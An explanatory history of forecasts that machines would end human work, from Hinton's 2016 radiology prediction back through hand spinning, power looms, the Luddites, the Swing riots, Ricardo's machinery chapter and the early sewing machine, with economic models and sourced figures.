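# Forecasts that machines would end human work, from farm machinery and the sewing machine to AI

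## What it means to forecast the end of work

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, demand for radiologists was growing fast, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

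Hinton's forecast is one of many made since the 1770s by people who watched new machines and predicted, with dread or hope, that human work would shrink or stop. Many of these were end-state forecasts, meaning claims about where mechanisation finally leads, such as no seamstresses, no jobs or a 15-hour working week. In *The Past and Future of Work*, the economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) find the worry as far back as Aristotle, and later in Ricardo, Marx and Keynes. They also complain that recent books on automation tend to cover this history in only one short, cheerful chapter.

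### Four claims in one forecast

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice that came with it (stop training radiologists). It helps to go further, because a forecast about machines and work usually runs four claims together:

1. A machine will be able to do a certain task.
2. Employers will adopt it by a certain date.
3. Employment in the occupation will fall as a result.
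4. The whole economy will have less work for people.

Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false. In radiology, the claim about capability has held up fairly well. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, and that some of these radiology tools could match or beat trained radiologists at interpreting images. Cleared devices are not necessarily in daily use, so this is weaker evidence about adoption. The claim about employment, which Hinton's advice assumed, has proved wrong. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites data showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, and an official projection of 5 per cent growth from 2024 to 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations. Radiologists who spoke to CNN pointed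 to an ageing population and doctors' growing demand for scans.

Part of the difficulty in forecasting the end of work is the step from tasks to jobs. A task is one piece of work within a job. Finding a nodule on a chest scan, for example, is one of a radiologist's many tasks. In *The Economics of Work and Technology* (2025), the economist Daniel Susskind describes two ideas that changed how economists think about technology. One is to look at tasks rather than count jobs, and the other is that machines both substitute for people at some tasks and raise the demand for people at the rest. Displacement is the loss of work when a machine takes over a task people did. It may eliminate somebody's job, or it may only take two hours out of a working day, which something else may fill.

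Machines have seldom taken a whole job. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed in some form. A few had disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a different technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. But an occupation can survive while losing most of its workers. American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports but mostly, on Bessen's account, because of technology and changing demand. The occupation survived, but a 1958 forecast that the work would end would have been nearly right about employment.

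Forecasts can get the date wrong because older technology stays in use after a new machine arrives. Sailing ships went on carrying cargo long into the age of steam, and water remained a major source of power for American factories until the end of the nineteenth century, as Schneider and Vipond point out. Politics can also delay a working machine. William Lee built a frame for knitting stockings in 1589 and asked the English crown for a patent, but Elizabeth I reputedly answered that the invention would make beggars of her subjects. A forecaster in 1589 could have described the frame perfectly and still been wrong by generations about when it would be widely used.

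### Idleness or leisure

Forecasts of misery and of liberation are often about the same machine. Suppose a country learns to make everything its people want in half the hours. It could leave half the workforce without a job or halve everyone's working week. A forecast about machines can cover at most the total hours of work, not how those hours are divided among workers. Who gets the free time, and whether any income comes with it, depends on wages, ownership, law and bargaining.

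Testing a prediction of mass idleness requires figures for employment and wages, while testing a prediction of leisure requires figures for hours and pay. Pay matters in the second case because most people would call a short week on half the money underemployment.

The usual name for the bad outcome is technological unemployment, Keynes's term for joblessness that arises when machines replace labour faster than other work appears. Schneider and Vipond note that some scholars use the term only when the unemployment rate of the whole economy changes, while others use it whenever people lose their jobs to a machine, even if other people gain new ones. That difference alone could keep many arguments about whether the Industrial Revolution "caused technological unemployment" from ever being settled. Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, more usefully distinguishes structural technological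 unemployment, in which there is not enough work to go round, from the frictional kind, in which work exists but the people who need it lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or will not take it because it clashes with their idea of who they are. The distinction matters a great deal to a forecaster because frictional technological unemployment can be severe while the total number of jobs is rising, although Susskind adds that it means little to the person without a job.

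### The lump of labour

Critics often answer predictions of mass idleness by citing the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does leaves less for people.

It is a mistake because people spend the money that machines save them. A machine that makes shirts more cheaply lowers their price, so people buy more shirts or spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to make. Over longer periods, a technology and the wealth it brings also create new tasks for people. Economists call this effect reinstatement, the term used in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). These tasks are hard to foresee. *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026) gives the example that nobody in Britain in the 1780s could have guessed that a single health service would one day employ more people than there were men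 on all the country's farms.

*LOMPIGHEID* (2018), a history of the idea, credits the phrase "lump of labour" to David Schloss, who was writing in 1891 about why British workmen disliked piecework, not about machines. Schloss thought they held back because they believed that a man who worked as hard as he could took work from someone else. Workmen may never have held such a theory; *If There Is Any Such Thing* (Sandwichman, 2017) calls it "a theory that never was". Fortune (2026) reported that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, relied on the lump-of-labour argument in May 2026 when he dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" as a "complete fantasy".

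Pointing out the lump-of-labor fallacy shows that the amount of work is not fixed, but not whether it will grow or shrink. *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reproduces a 1917 passage in which Robert Hoxie, who studied American trade unions, granted that the economists were right about society as a whole over a long enough period, but said that no such whole exists for the workers themselves. A hand-loom weaver gains little from a job that opens twenty years later, in another town, for somebody else's daughter. Even Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, which says the alarm about AI may be overdone, sees a real risk that governments and central banks will act too slowly to repair short-term damage.

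Susskind's deeper objection is that growing demand for goods is not the same as growing demand for human work. British farming now produces about five times what it did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. Those workers' successors found other work, but only because there was other work that people did better than machines. Someone who expects machines to do the new work too can forecast the end of jobs without assuming that the amount of work is fixed. Horses are an uncomfortable precedent. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that for 600 years before 1900 the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, held steady or rose, and every prediction of their demise failed. After that, the horses disappeared. Whether the same could happen to people depends on what machines will be able to do, which the lump of labour argument does not address.

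### What a lower price does to hours

The effect is easier to determine within one industry, because it depends largely on how buyers respond to a lower price. This response is measured by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen builds a small model of the cloth trade around this measure, and the core of the model has four steps.

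Let a new machine raise output per hour *k*-fold. Assume that labour is the only cost, that wages stay where they are, and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers. Then:

- the price falls to 1/*k* of its old level;
- purchases rise by the factor *k*^*e*, where *e* is the elasticity (and stays constant as the price falls);
- each unit now needs only 1/*k* of the labour it needed before;
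- so total hours change by the factor *k*^*e* ÷ *k*, which is *k*^(*e*−1).

The same machine can raise or lower the hours a trade works, depending on *e*. Suppose it doubles hourly output in a trade that spends 1,000 hours making 1,000 yards of cloth, so that *k* = 2 and the price halves. If *e* is 0.5, buyers take about 1,414 yards, which need 707 hours. If *e* is 1.5, they take about 2,828 yards, which need 1,414 hours. If *e* is exactly 1, they take 2,000 yards, and hours stay at 1,000.

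A better machine reduces hours of work further when demand is inelastic and increases them further when demand is elastic. If output per hour rises tenfold, hours fall to 0.32 of their old level at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and rise to 3.16 times that level at 1.5. Faster technical change therefore creates jobs faster where demand is elastic enough and the machine does not replace people completely, which is why Bessen rejects the common view that faster change must destroy more jobs.

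Total hours of work can rise even as each hour produces more, as happened in American cotton textiles. During the nineteenth century, the industry's output per hour grew nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, which implies that hours worked more than tripled. Population and incomes also grew, so the lower price of cloth does not explain the whole increase.

The assumptions carry a lot of weight, and the one about costs is the easiest to overlook. Suppose wages make up only 40 per cent of the price of cloth, with raw cotton, fuel and the rest unchanged. Doubling output per hour now cuts the price by 20 per cent instead of 50. At an elasticity of 1.5 purchases rise by about 40 per cent, each yard takes half the labour, and hours in the trade *fall* to 0.70 of their old level. An elasticity that created work in the simple case now destroys it, and the trade would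 need one of about 3.1 just to stand still. (Some of the lost hours turn up elsewhere, among the people who grow the extra cotton.)

Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen explains this by noting that people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most of its possible uses are not yet worth the price, so demand is elastic. Once people have their clothes and curtains, another price cut increases sales very little. By Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. Doubling output per hour would multiply hours worked by about 2.2 at the 1810 elasticity, but almost halve them at the 1995 one. Jobs in steel and car manufacturing followed the same course, growing for decades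 alongside productivity and then shrinking. A forecaster who looked only at employment figures during the long rise would have had no warning of the fall.

The formula also assumes that people still do some of the work. If a machine does the whole job, the hours of human work stay at zero however much demand for the product rises.

Total hours worked also don't show what happens to individual workers. Schneider and Vipond report that mechanisation in British bootmaking removed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000, a net loss of about 8,000. But the workers who held the old jobs when the machines arrived did not move into the new ones.

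A forecast of the end of work therefore has to be checked on several points, and being right on one doesn't show that it was right on the others. The points are whether the technology came to do what the forecaster said it would, whether it did so by the date given, what happened to the number of jobs, what happened to the hours and pay of the people who still had them, and who bore the loss. People can lose out even when a forecast fails. A young doctor writing in The New Republic eight years after Hinton's remark knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions that radiology was finished.

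## Spinning, weaving and threshing machines, 1770–1840

In 1770 more people in Britain probably spun yarn for pay than did any other work outside farming. Nearly all of them were women and children, who worked at home on spinning wheels and fitted the work around harvests and housework. A merchant usually supplied the wool, flax or cotton and paid by the piece. By the 1830s factories had taken over all of this work. Popular histories of automation tend to begin with the Luddites, a generation after 1770, and so leave out spinning, the largest case.

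### The end of hand spinning

In the 1760s James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, a hand-turned frame on which one person could spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, ran on water power, and later machines ran on steam. Cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and wool and flax followed. Between 1760 and 1830 output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold. Demand for yarn also grew a great deal, but by less than that, so fewer spinners were needed.

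In the 1770s, spinners and their families broke machines they saw as a threat to their work. A 1780 booklet contained a proposal to tax the machines because they replaced workers, which may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire the same year, but the government did nothing about it (Humphries and Schneider, 2018, *Stranded spinsters*).

Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so the size of the loss is hard to establish. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, summarises the attempt he published in the journal *Past & Present* in 2026. He estimates that about 700,000 people, 8 per cent of the British population, worked as spinners around 1770. He then searched more than 200 written sources for reports of what work women could get and where. The most important came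 from three dates:

- Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he covered.
- In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal.
- In 1834, of the 1,563 parishes that answered a royal commission on poor relief, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none at all.

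These surveys cover different places, so Schneider also compared only the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, more than 40 per cent of them had spinning, and only one was short of work for women. By 1834, none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work.

The new factories did not make up the loss. In 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider estimates that about 7.5 per cent of the population had to find some other kind of work. Some surely did. Humphries and Schneider think factory pay in the 1790s was about double what hand spinners had averaged over the century, but a spinner in Suffolk could not easily move to where the yarn trade had gone. The early mills stood beside rivers, often in remote places, and their owners wanted many women and children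 but few men, so moving made little sense for a whole family. Many owners took on pauper orphans instead.

The replies of 1834 are uncertain evidence of the machines' effect, because arable farms were also hiring fewer people by then, and a parish officer who wrote that women had no work was not separating the two causes. Still, a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Eden's fairly cheerful picture of 1797 is somewhat at odds with Schneider's working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), which dates the harm from the 1780s. The most likely explanation is that the machines took over cotton first and the other fibres later. Anyone who predicted in 1780 that machines would end hand spinning and its jobs was right, but the full loss took about fifty years.

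### The weavers' boom and collapse

Cheap yarn had the opposite effect on weaving, which in 1790 was still done on hand looms, usually in cottages. The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the number of weavers in Britain at close to 250,000 at the peak, around 1810–20. In 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer, but in the best years of the wars with France he earned two or three times as much.

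Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* says the spinning machines did little harm at first because this boom allowed many displaced spinners to take up weaving. That was probably true of some families in Lancashire. But the new weaving work was mostly for men in the northern textile districts, while the spinners were mostly women who lived all over the country.

Allen argues that the hand-weaving boom destroyed itself, because weavers' high pay made even a bad machine worth buying. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The loom was still profitable because a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who tended it earned less than hand weavers. A separate new machine coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste beforehand, a job that weavers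 had previously had to stop weaving to do, so one woman with an assistant could mind two looms. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed a speed of about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, which he thinks no loom reached until 1822.

Irish linen is his best evidence. The cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, yet manufacturers in Ulster still wove by hand in the 1840s, when a hand-loom weaver cost them about a shilling a day. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. A forecast based only on what the loom could do, without considering Irish wages, would have put the change decades too early.

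In England, hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed before their numbers did, so a count of jobs would have missed the early decline. Cotton weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine, but in 1820 their numbers were still near the peak. The end of the wartime boom, in a trade crowded with recent entrants, probably explains a good part of this fall in pay. The magazine blames the power loom, which seems too simple for these years because, by Allen's account, only a few firms had installed power looms by 1820. Power looms caused the later decline. The price of cloth kept falling after 1820, and weavers' pay fell with it, followed by their numbers. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver.

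In 1840 it was still doubtful whether a machine could ever weave certain fabrics, according to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*. Even so, the best that officials could suggest for the weavers was help in leaving a decaying trade.

### What the Luddites wanted

The belief that machines will end work is unfairly named after the Luddites. Their movement began near Nottingham in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. They signed their threats with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, and in each region they broke the machines that threatened the local trade. Around Nottingham they broke wide knitting frames. The knitting frame was more than two hundred years old by then, and many of the men who smashed frames made their living on one.

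Knitters objected to how some employers used the frames. A hosier could use a wide frame to make a broad sheet of fabric, which he cut up and stitched into cheap, poor stockings, and he could have it worked by someone who had never served an apprenticeship. Knitters wanted those practices stopped and the customary rates paid. Lancashire weavers petitioned for higher minimum wages. The National Archives' *Record revealed* describes the protests as aimed at employers who used machines to replace skilled workers and drive down wages. A reward poster of January 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, supports this. After attackers broke three frames, the workmen who used them signed a statement of the prices they received, adding that their master and the hosier had never "abated" them. The statement suggests that people in Nottingham understood frame-breakers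 to be targeting employers who cut pay.

The Luddites' forecast, as far as they made one, was that certain machines in certain hands would cheapen skilled labour in their own trades. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth with hand shears, came closest to forecasting the end of their own work, because the shearing frame did their main task. These were not forecasts that the country would run out of work. The Lancashire weavers, at least, were right about their pay. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent some 12,000 troops against the movement.

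### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In the grain counties of southern and eastern England, the task that machines took over was a season's work within a job. Threshing means beating the grain out of the husk, and labourers did it by hand with a flail through the winter, when farms had little else for them to do. It brought in up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers took it up faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. With horses to drive it, a worker threshed about five times as much as before, and with water power about ten times. (Machines for the harvest itself came later.)

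In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities in England, in the name of a mythical Captain Swing. Historians had long blamed the machines, along with a bad harvest, the loss of common land, strained poor relief and news of revolution in France. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to separate the machines' effect from that of the other causes.

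No census recorded where threshing machines were, so the researchers searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, mostly for farms to let or for sale. They added the machines listed in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent where they found a machine and 13.6 per cent where they found none.

That gap could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had fewer machines for this reason, which Caprettini and Voth argue was unrelated to how angry the labourers were. These parishes also had fewer riots. Using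 only the differences in machine numbers that came from soil, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the plain comparison.

The evidence that machines increased unrest is more convincing than the estimate of how much. Before 1830 clay and lighter parishes had similar levels of unrest, which is consistent with machines causing the later difference. But wheat parishes also depended more on winter threshing and on the price of wheat, and either could have led to unrest in a bad year, whether or not a parish had a machine. The estimate of six riots per machine also covers only machines that were mentioned in print, and most were not. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements. If the sources recorded roughly one machine in nine, the effect of each machine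 would be nearer 0.7 of a riot, which is still large compared with the parish average of 0.3.

The evidence on unemployment is thinner. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment in 1834 as 7.6 per cent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Their summary table gives average winter unemployment as 12.8 per cent, so the two lower figures are probably the rise from summer to winter. Summer unemployment was no higher in parishes with machines, as one would expect if the machines replaced only winter work.

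Whether labourers had other ways to make a living seems to have mattered a great deal. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where enclosure had taken away the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match and that the task is to explain why the forest was dry.

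The riots may also have delayed the spread of machines. In an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This finding deserves less weight than the study's others because the published article does not repeat it.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He wrote to the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, who had expressed doubts, that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour". According to a history of the dispute by GPP, the policy office of Portugal's agriculture ministry, McCulloch came round to this view and set out a full defence of it in 1821. That same year, Ricardo retracted the view in a new chapter in the third edition of his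 main book.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo fairly sets out his earlier reasoning. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but buyers want only twice as many. The stocking trade now needs half its old labour. The capital that paid the discharged workers still exists, and its owner will want to use it, so he will hire them to make something else. Wages stay where they were, goods become cheaper, and everyone gains.

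He now thought the error was to assume that whatever raises a country's *net* income also raises its *gross* income. Gross income is everything the country produces in a year. Net income is what remains as rent and profit for landlords and capitalists after workers are paid. Employers care about net income, but the number of workers a country can support depends on gross income. He used an example to show that the two need not rise together.

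A capitalist who farms and manufactures necessaries has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is for wages. In an ordinary year his men produce food and necessaries worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of this as profit, a 10 per cent return on his £20,000, and has £13,000 left to pay wages again. One year he sets half his men to build a machine, while the other half keep producing food and necessaries.

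| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages he pays | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries his men produce | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of the machine | none | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| His profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Fund left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist still has £20,000 once he has the machine: £7,000 in buildings, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in the wage fund. He still makes £2,000, which will buy more if the machine has made goods cheaper. But the wage fund has fallen by 58 per cent. At the old wage, 58 of every 100 men have no work. *The Machinery Question* instead interprets the example as a pay cut, in which he keeps all the men and each earns 42 per cent of his old wage. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded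 on prejudice and error".

The harm in this example comes from how the capitalist pays for the machine. Half the men produce no food for a year, and the wage fund stays permanently smaller by that amount. If he had paid for the machine out of new savings, the fund could have stayed at £13,000. Ricardo wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention only to make the principle clear, and that real machines arrive gradually and mostly use new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more and hire more, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

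The same chapter gives a shorter example that doesn't depend on building anything. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would yield him more if he fed it to horses, so he buys horses to replace them. Unless the farm's income rises enough to employ the fifty men as well, they have to look for work in manufacturing or as servants.

Knowable Magazine, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, suggests that Ricardo changed his mind because he had seen what power looms did to the weavers. He may have, but the chapter is poor evidence for it. He credits "further reflection", the mistake he admits is theoretical, and cloth-making appears only as another hypothetical case. He also wrote that machinery and labour are in constant competition and that a machine often cannot be used until wages rise, which does fit the weavers' case closely. Two centuries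 later, Allen found the same thing in the accounts of the power loom.

### The compensation theorists reply

Ricardo's new chapter shocked McCulloch, GPP reports. McCulloch replied that if Ricardo was right, the laws against the Luddites were a disgrace. He went on defending what is known as compensation theory, the claim that machinery creates as much work as it destroys. Karl Marx rejected the theory but gave the classic statement of it in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital*. According to Marx, James Mill, McCulloch, Robert Torrens, Nassau Senior and John Stuart Mill all held that a machine that displaces workers "simultaneously and necessarily" frees enough capital to employ them.

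The people on that list disagreed with one another. The economist Hans Neisser, in an essay that a blog reproduced in 2014, separates two arguments. McCulloch's was about spending, like the modern reply to the lump of labour fallacy. He held that whatever people produce gives someone the income to buy it, without exception. John Stuart Mill thought this was confused, because demand for goods is not demand for labour. A lady who buys machine-made lace, for example, does not add to the fund that pays wages. The second argument came from economists who followed Ricardo in looking at that fund. They argued that profits from machinery would enlarge it in time, so they had to admit that it could shrink first.

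Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machinery could lower wages in two cases. The first was when people built it with labour that would otherwise have made goods for workers, as in Ricardo's £20,000 example. The second was when the machine itself consumed more of the workers' goods than it produced, as horses could. With those exceptions, Senior's theory differed little from Ricardo's. Ricardo too expected displaced workers to find places in the end, partly as servants of the newly rich and partly through new investment, according to the historian Samuel Hollander, whom Liberty Fund (2015) quotes. Ricardo wrote that new savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the one the machine had used up. The two men mainly disagreed about how long that would take, and nobody in 1821 had the figures to settle it.

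### Engels' pause

Economic historians now have figures for output and wages in this period, though they dispute them. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the stagnation in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845. In Allen's model, the new technology made capital scarce and therefore very profitable. Capitalists saved part of their profits, and by mid-century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

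This is close to what Ricardo expected from saving, except that it took about two generations rather than happening "soon". It is much harder to reconcile with "simultaneously". But it doesn't support Ricardo's example, because the country's gross produce grew, even per worker, rather than falling. He had written that the labouring class would gain considerably in such a case, but for decades it gained very little.

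Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause. Using newer estimates of national output, he finds that output per worker rose by 15.9 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by 11.6 per cent, a small gap. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. On Crafts's figures it hardly changes, and profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents. Crafts thinks the puzzle is why the famous machines raised productivity so slowly.

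Crafts probably has the better case on the shares of income, because he could measure wages against the prices of what Britain produced, which Allen could not do in 2009. But workers lived on what their wages could buy, and by that measure some of the gap remains. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as real earnings.

Neither average describes many people. Allen showed in his later study that in Lancashire the real pay of building labourers rose steadily, that of farm labourers barely moved, and that of hand-loom weavers rose sharply and then fell to bare subsistence. A wage average also misses the loss to a household where the father's pay held up but the mother lost her income from spinning, which is why Schneider wants unemployment counted in any account of living standards.

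Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay roughly constant as capitalism developed. Ricardo and Malthus thought population would grow whenever incomes rose and push wages back down, while Marx thought labour-saving machinery would keep wages from rising. British wages began to rise at about the time Engels published his book, and by 1900 they had more than doubled.

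## What people expected of the sewing machine, 1830–1867

By the 1830s machines spun the yarn and wove much of the cloth, but people still sewed it by hand. In American cities most people who sewed for a living were women, and few workers earned less. When inventors began to show machines that could sew, some people predicted that these women would starve, and others that women of every class would have time to rest.

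### Who sewed, and for what pay

In *If I Didn't Have My Sewing Machine*, Baron and Klepp divide American needlewomen into dressmakers and seamstresses. Dressmakers were skilled, made whole garments for well-off clients, and earned good wages with room and board. Seamstresses were far more numerous and lived by outwork, sewing at home for a manufacturer or middleman who usually paid by the piece. A tailor cut the cloth in his shop. The seamstress carried the pieces home, sewed the seams, made the buttonholes, attached the buttons, and usually washed and ironed the garment before she took it back.

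In the 1820s a seamstress working twelve to fourteen hours a day, six days a week, finished six to nine shirts a week at about 12½ cents each. She earned roughly 75 cents to $1.13 a week and had to buy her own candles, fuel and needles. Mathew Carey, a Philadelphia publisher who spent his last years campaigning for these women, estimated in 1833 that a seamstress could earn $58.50 in a year of full work, but only $36.40 allowing for weeks without work. By 1853 New York shirtmakers got 5 cents a shirt and averaged 50 cents a week over the year, when a woman in a factory might earn $3 or $4 a week.

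Most seamstresses could not take factory jobs. Carey thought that 3,000 of Philadelphia's 5,000 or 6,000 seamstresses in 1830 were widows with small children. He also quoted an estimate that half of all needlewomen were aged and a fifth infirm, according to *Seam Stresses*, a popular history in *Invention & Technology*. They needed work they could do at home, around children or illness, and sewing was one of the few paid jobs that people thought respectable for women. Contractors kept pay low by also giving work to prisons, poorhouses, farmers' wives and church sewing circles.

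A machine that took over sewing would therefore threaten people who already had no other work to turn to. But Baron and Klepp argue that these workers' low pay also delayed its adoption, because master tailors had little reason to mechanise while hand sewing cost them so little, much as low wages for weavers delayed the power loom in Ulster.

### How the machine forms a stitch

Some early inventors copied hand sewing, in which the needle passes right through the cloth and back, and the fingers release it and catch it again on each side. Cooper (1968), in *The Invention of the Sewing Machine*, describes a French patent of 1804 for a device that passed an ordinary needle between pincers on either side of the cloth. The needle could carry only a short length of thread, so someone had to stop often to rethread it.

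The most successful machines made a different stitch, the lockstitch, which uses two threads. To form one, the machine:

1. pushes a needle with its eye near the point through the cloth, carrying the upper thread with it;
2. starts to draw the needle back, which leaves a loop of slack thread under the cloth;
3. sends a shuttle with a second thread through the loop;
4. withdraws the needle and pulls both threads tight, so that they lock together inside the cloth;
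5. moves the cloth forward by the length of one stitch.

The needle never passes completely through the cloth, so the machine never has to let go of the needle, and the upper thread can run from a full spool. The rival chainstitch needs only one thread, which the machine loops through itself as in knitting. However, a broken stitch can unravel the seam.

Walter Hunt, a New York inventor, built a lockstitch machine between 1832 and 1834 but did not patent it. Elias Howe, a Boston machinist who knew nothing of Hunt's work, patented one in 1846. Howe's machine held the cloth upright on a plate of pins and sewed only straight seams. The operator had to stop and pin the cloth again after each plate's length. The machine beat the combined output of five expert seamstresses in an 1845 race, but Howe found no buyer at $300.

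Isaac Singer, an actor and inventor, patented a more practical sewing machine in 1851. Its needle moved up and down over a flat table, and a foot treadle left both hands free. His company's machines could eventually sew curves and seams of any length.

The machine only formed the stitch, so the operator needed both hands to guide the cloth, a task still difficult for robots. Every machine also needed its own operator. Workers sewed buttonholes and buttons by hand until the 1870s. They did finishing and basting, the loose stitching that holds pieces together before the final seam, by hand well into the twentieth century.

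### How much time it saved on a shirt

In February 1867, *Godey's Lady's Book*, a women's magazine published in Philadelphia, printed a calculation that a shirt took 20,620 stitches and about 14 hours to sew by hand. Baron and Klepp trace the stitch count to that month's issue. Some accounts date the calculation to 1860, probably because the 14-hour figure was already in circulation. An 1860 article reproduced by Inverse gives 14 hours for a gentleman's shirt by hand and one hour by machine. A few years later, the British magazine *Once a Week* printed more exact times from tests by an American sewing-machine company: 14 hours 26 minutes by hand and 1 hour 16 minutes by machine.

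These figures are consistent with one another. According to Once a Week, a good needlewoman made 23 stitches a minute in fine linen, so 20,620 stitches would take her just under 15 hours. A treadle machine made 640 a minute and would have needed 32 minutes for the same number. Since the whole shirt took 76 minutes by machine, more than half the time must have gone on something other than machine stitching, presumably handling the cloth and doing the remaining parts by hand. So a machine that stitched 28 times as fast as a woman made a shirt only 11 times as fast, and a frock coat only about 6 times as fast (2 hours 38 minutes, against 16 hours 35 minutes by hand).

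The company that ran the tests was selling the machines, so even these ratios may be generous. They also apply to a gentleman's shirt, while the poorest outworkers sewed much simpler ones. The *New York Daily Tribune* reported in 1845 that a fast seamstress could make two of these simpler shirts by hand in a day.

### The tailors of Paris

Barthélemy Thimonnier, a French tailor, patented a chainstitch machine in 1830. He and his partners installed about 80 of them in a workshop in the rue de Sèvres in Paris to sew army uniforms, and a crowd of tailors attacked it in January 1831. The newspaper *Le Moniteur* reported the attack that month, and a legal newspaper covered the tailors' trial in February. Cooper and Invention & Technology both describe the workshop as running in 1841. That date also appears in Scientific American's *The Sewing Machine* (1869), in which Thimonnier flees the mob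 in 1841 and then returns to Paris in 1834. The 1841 date is almost certainly a slip that other writers copied.

Many accounts also describe the mob destroying all 80 machines. According to reports from 1831, about 150 tailors came to break them, but soldiers and National Guardsmen stopped them and arrested 75. The authorities had reason to play down any success the tailors had, because the city had overthrown a king six months earlier. According to PATSTEC's *Pièces de machine à coudre détruites en 1831*, a French heritage record, a museum in Le Puy-en-Velay holds fragments of one of the wrecked machines, so the tailors did break at least one.

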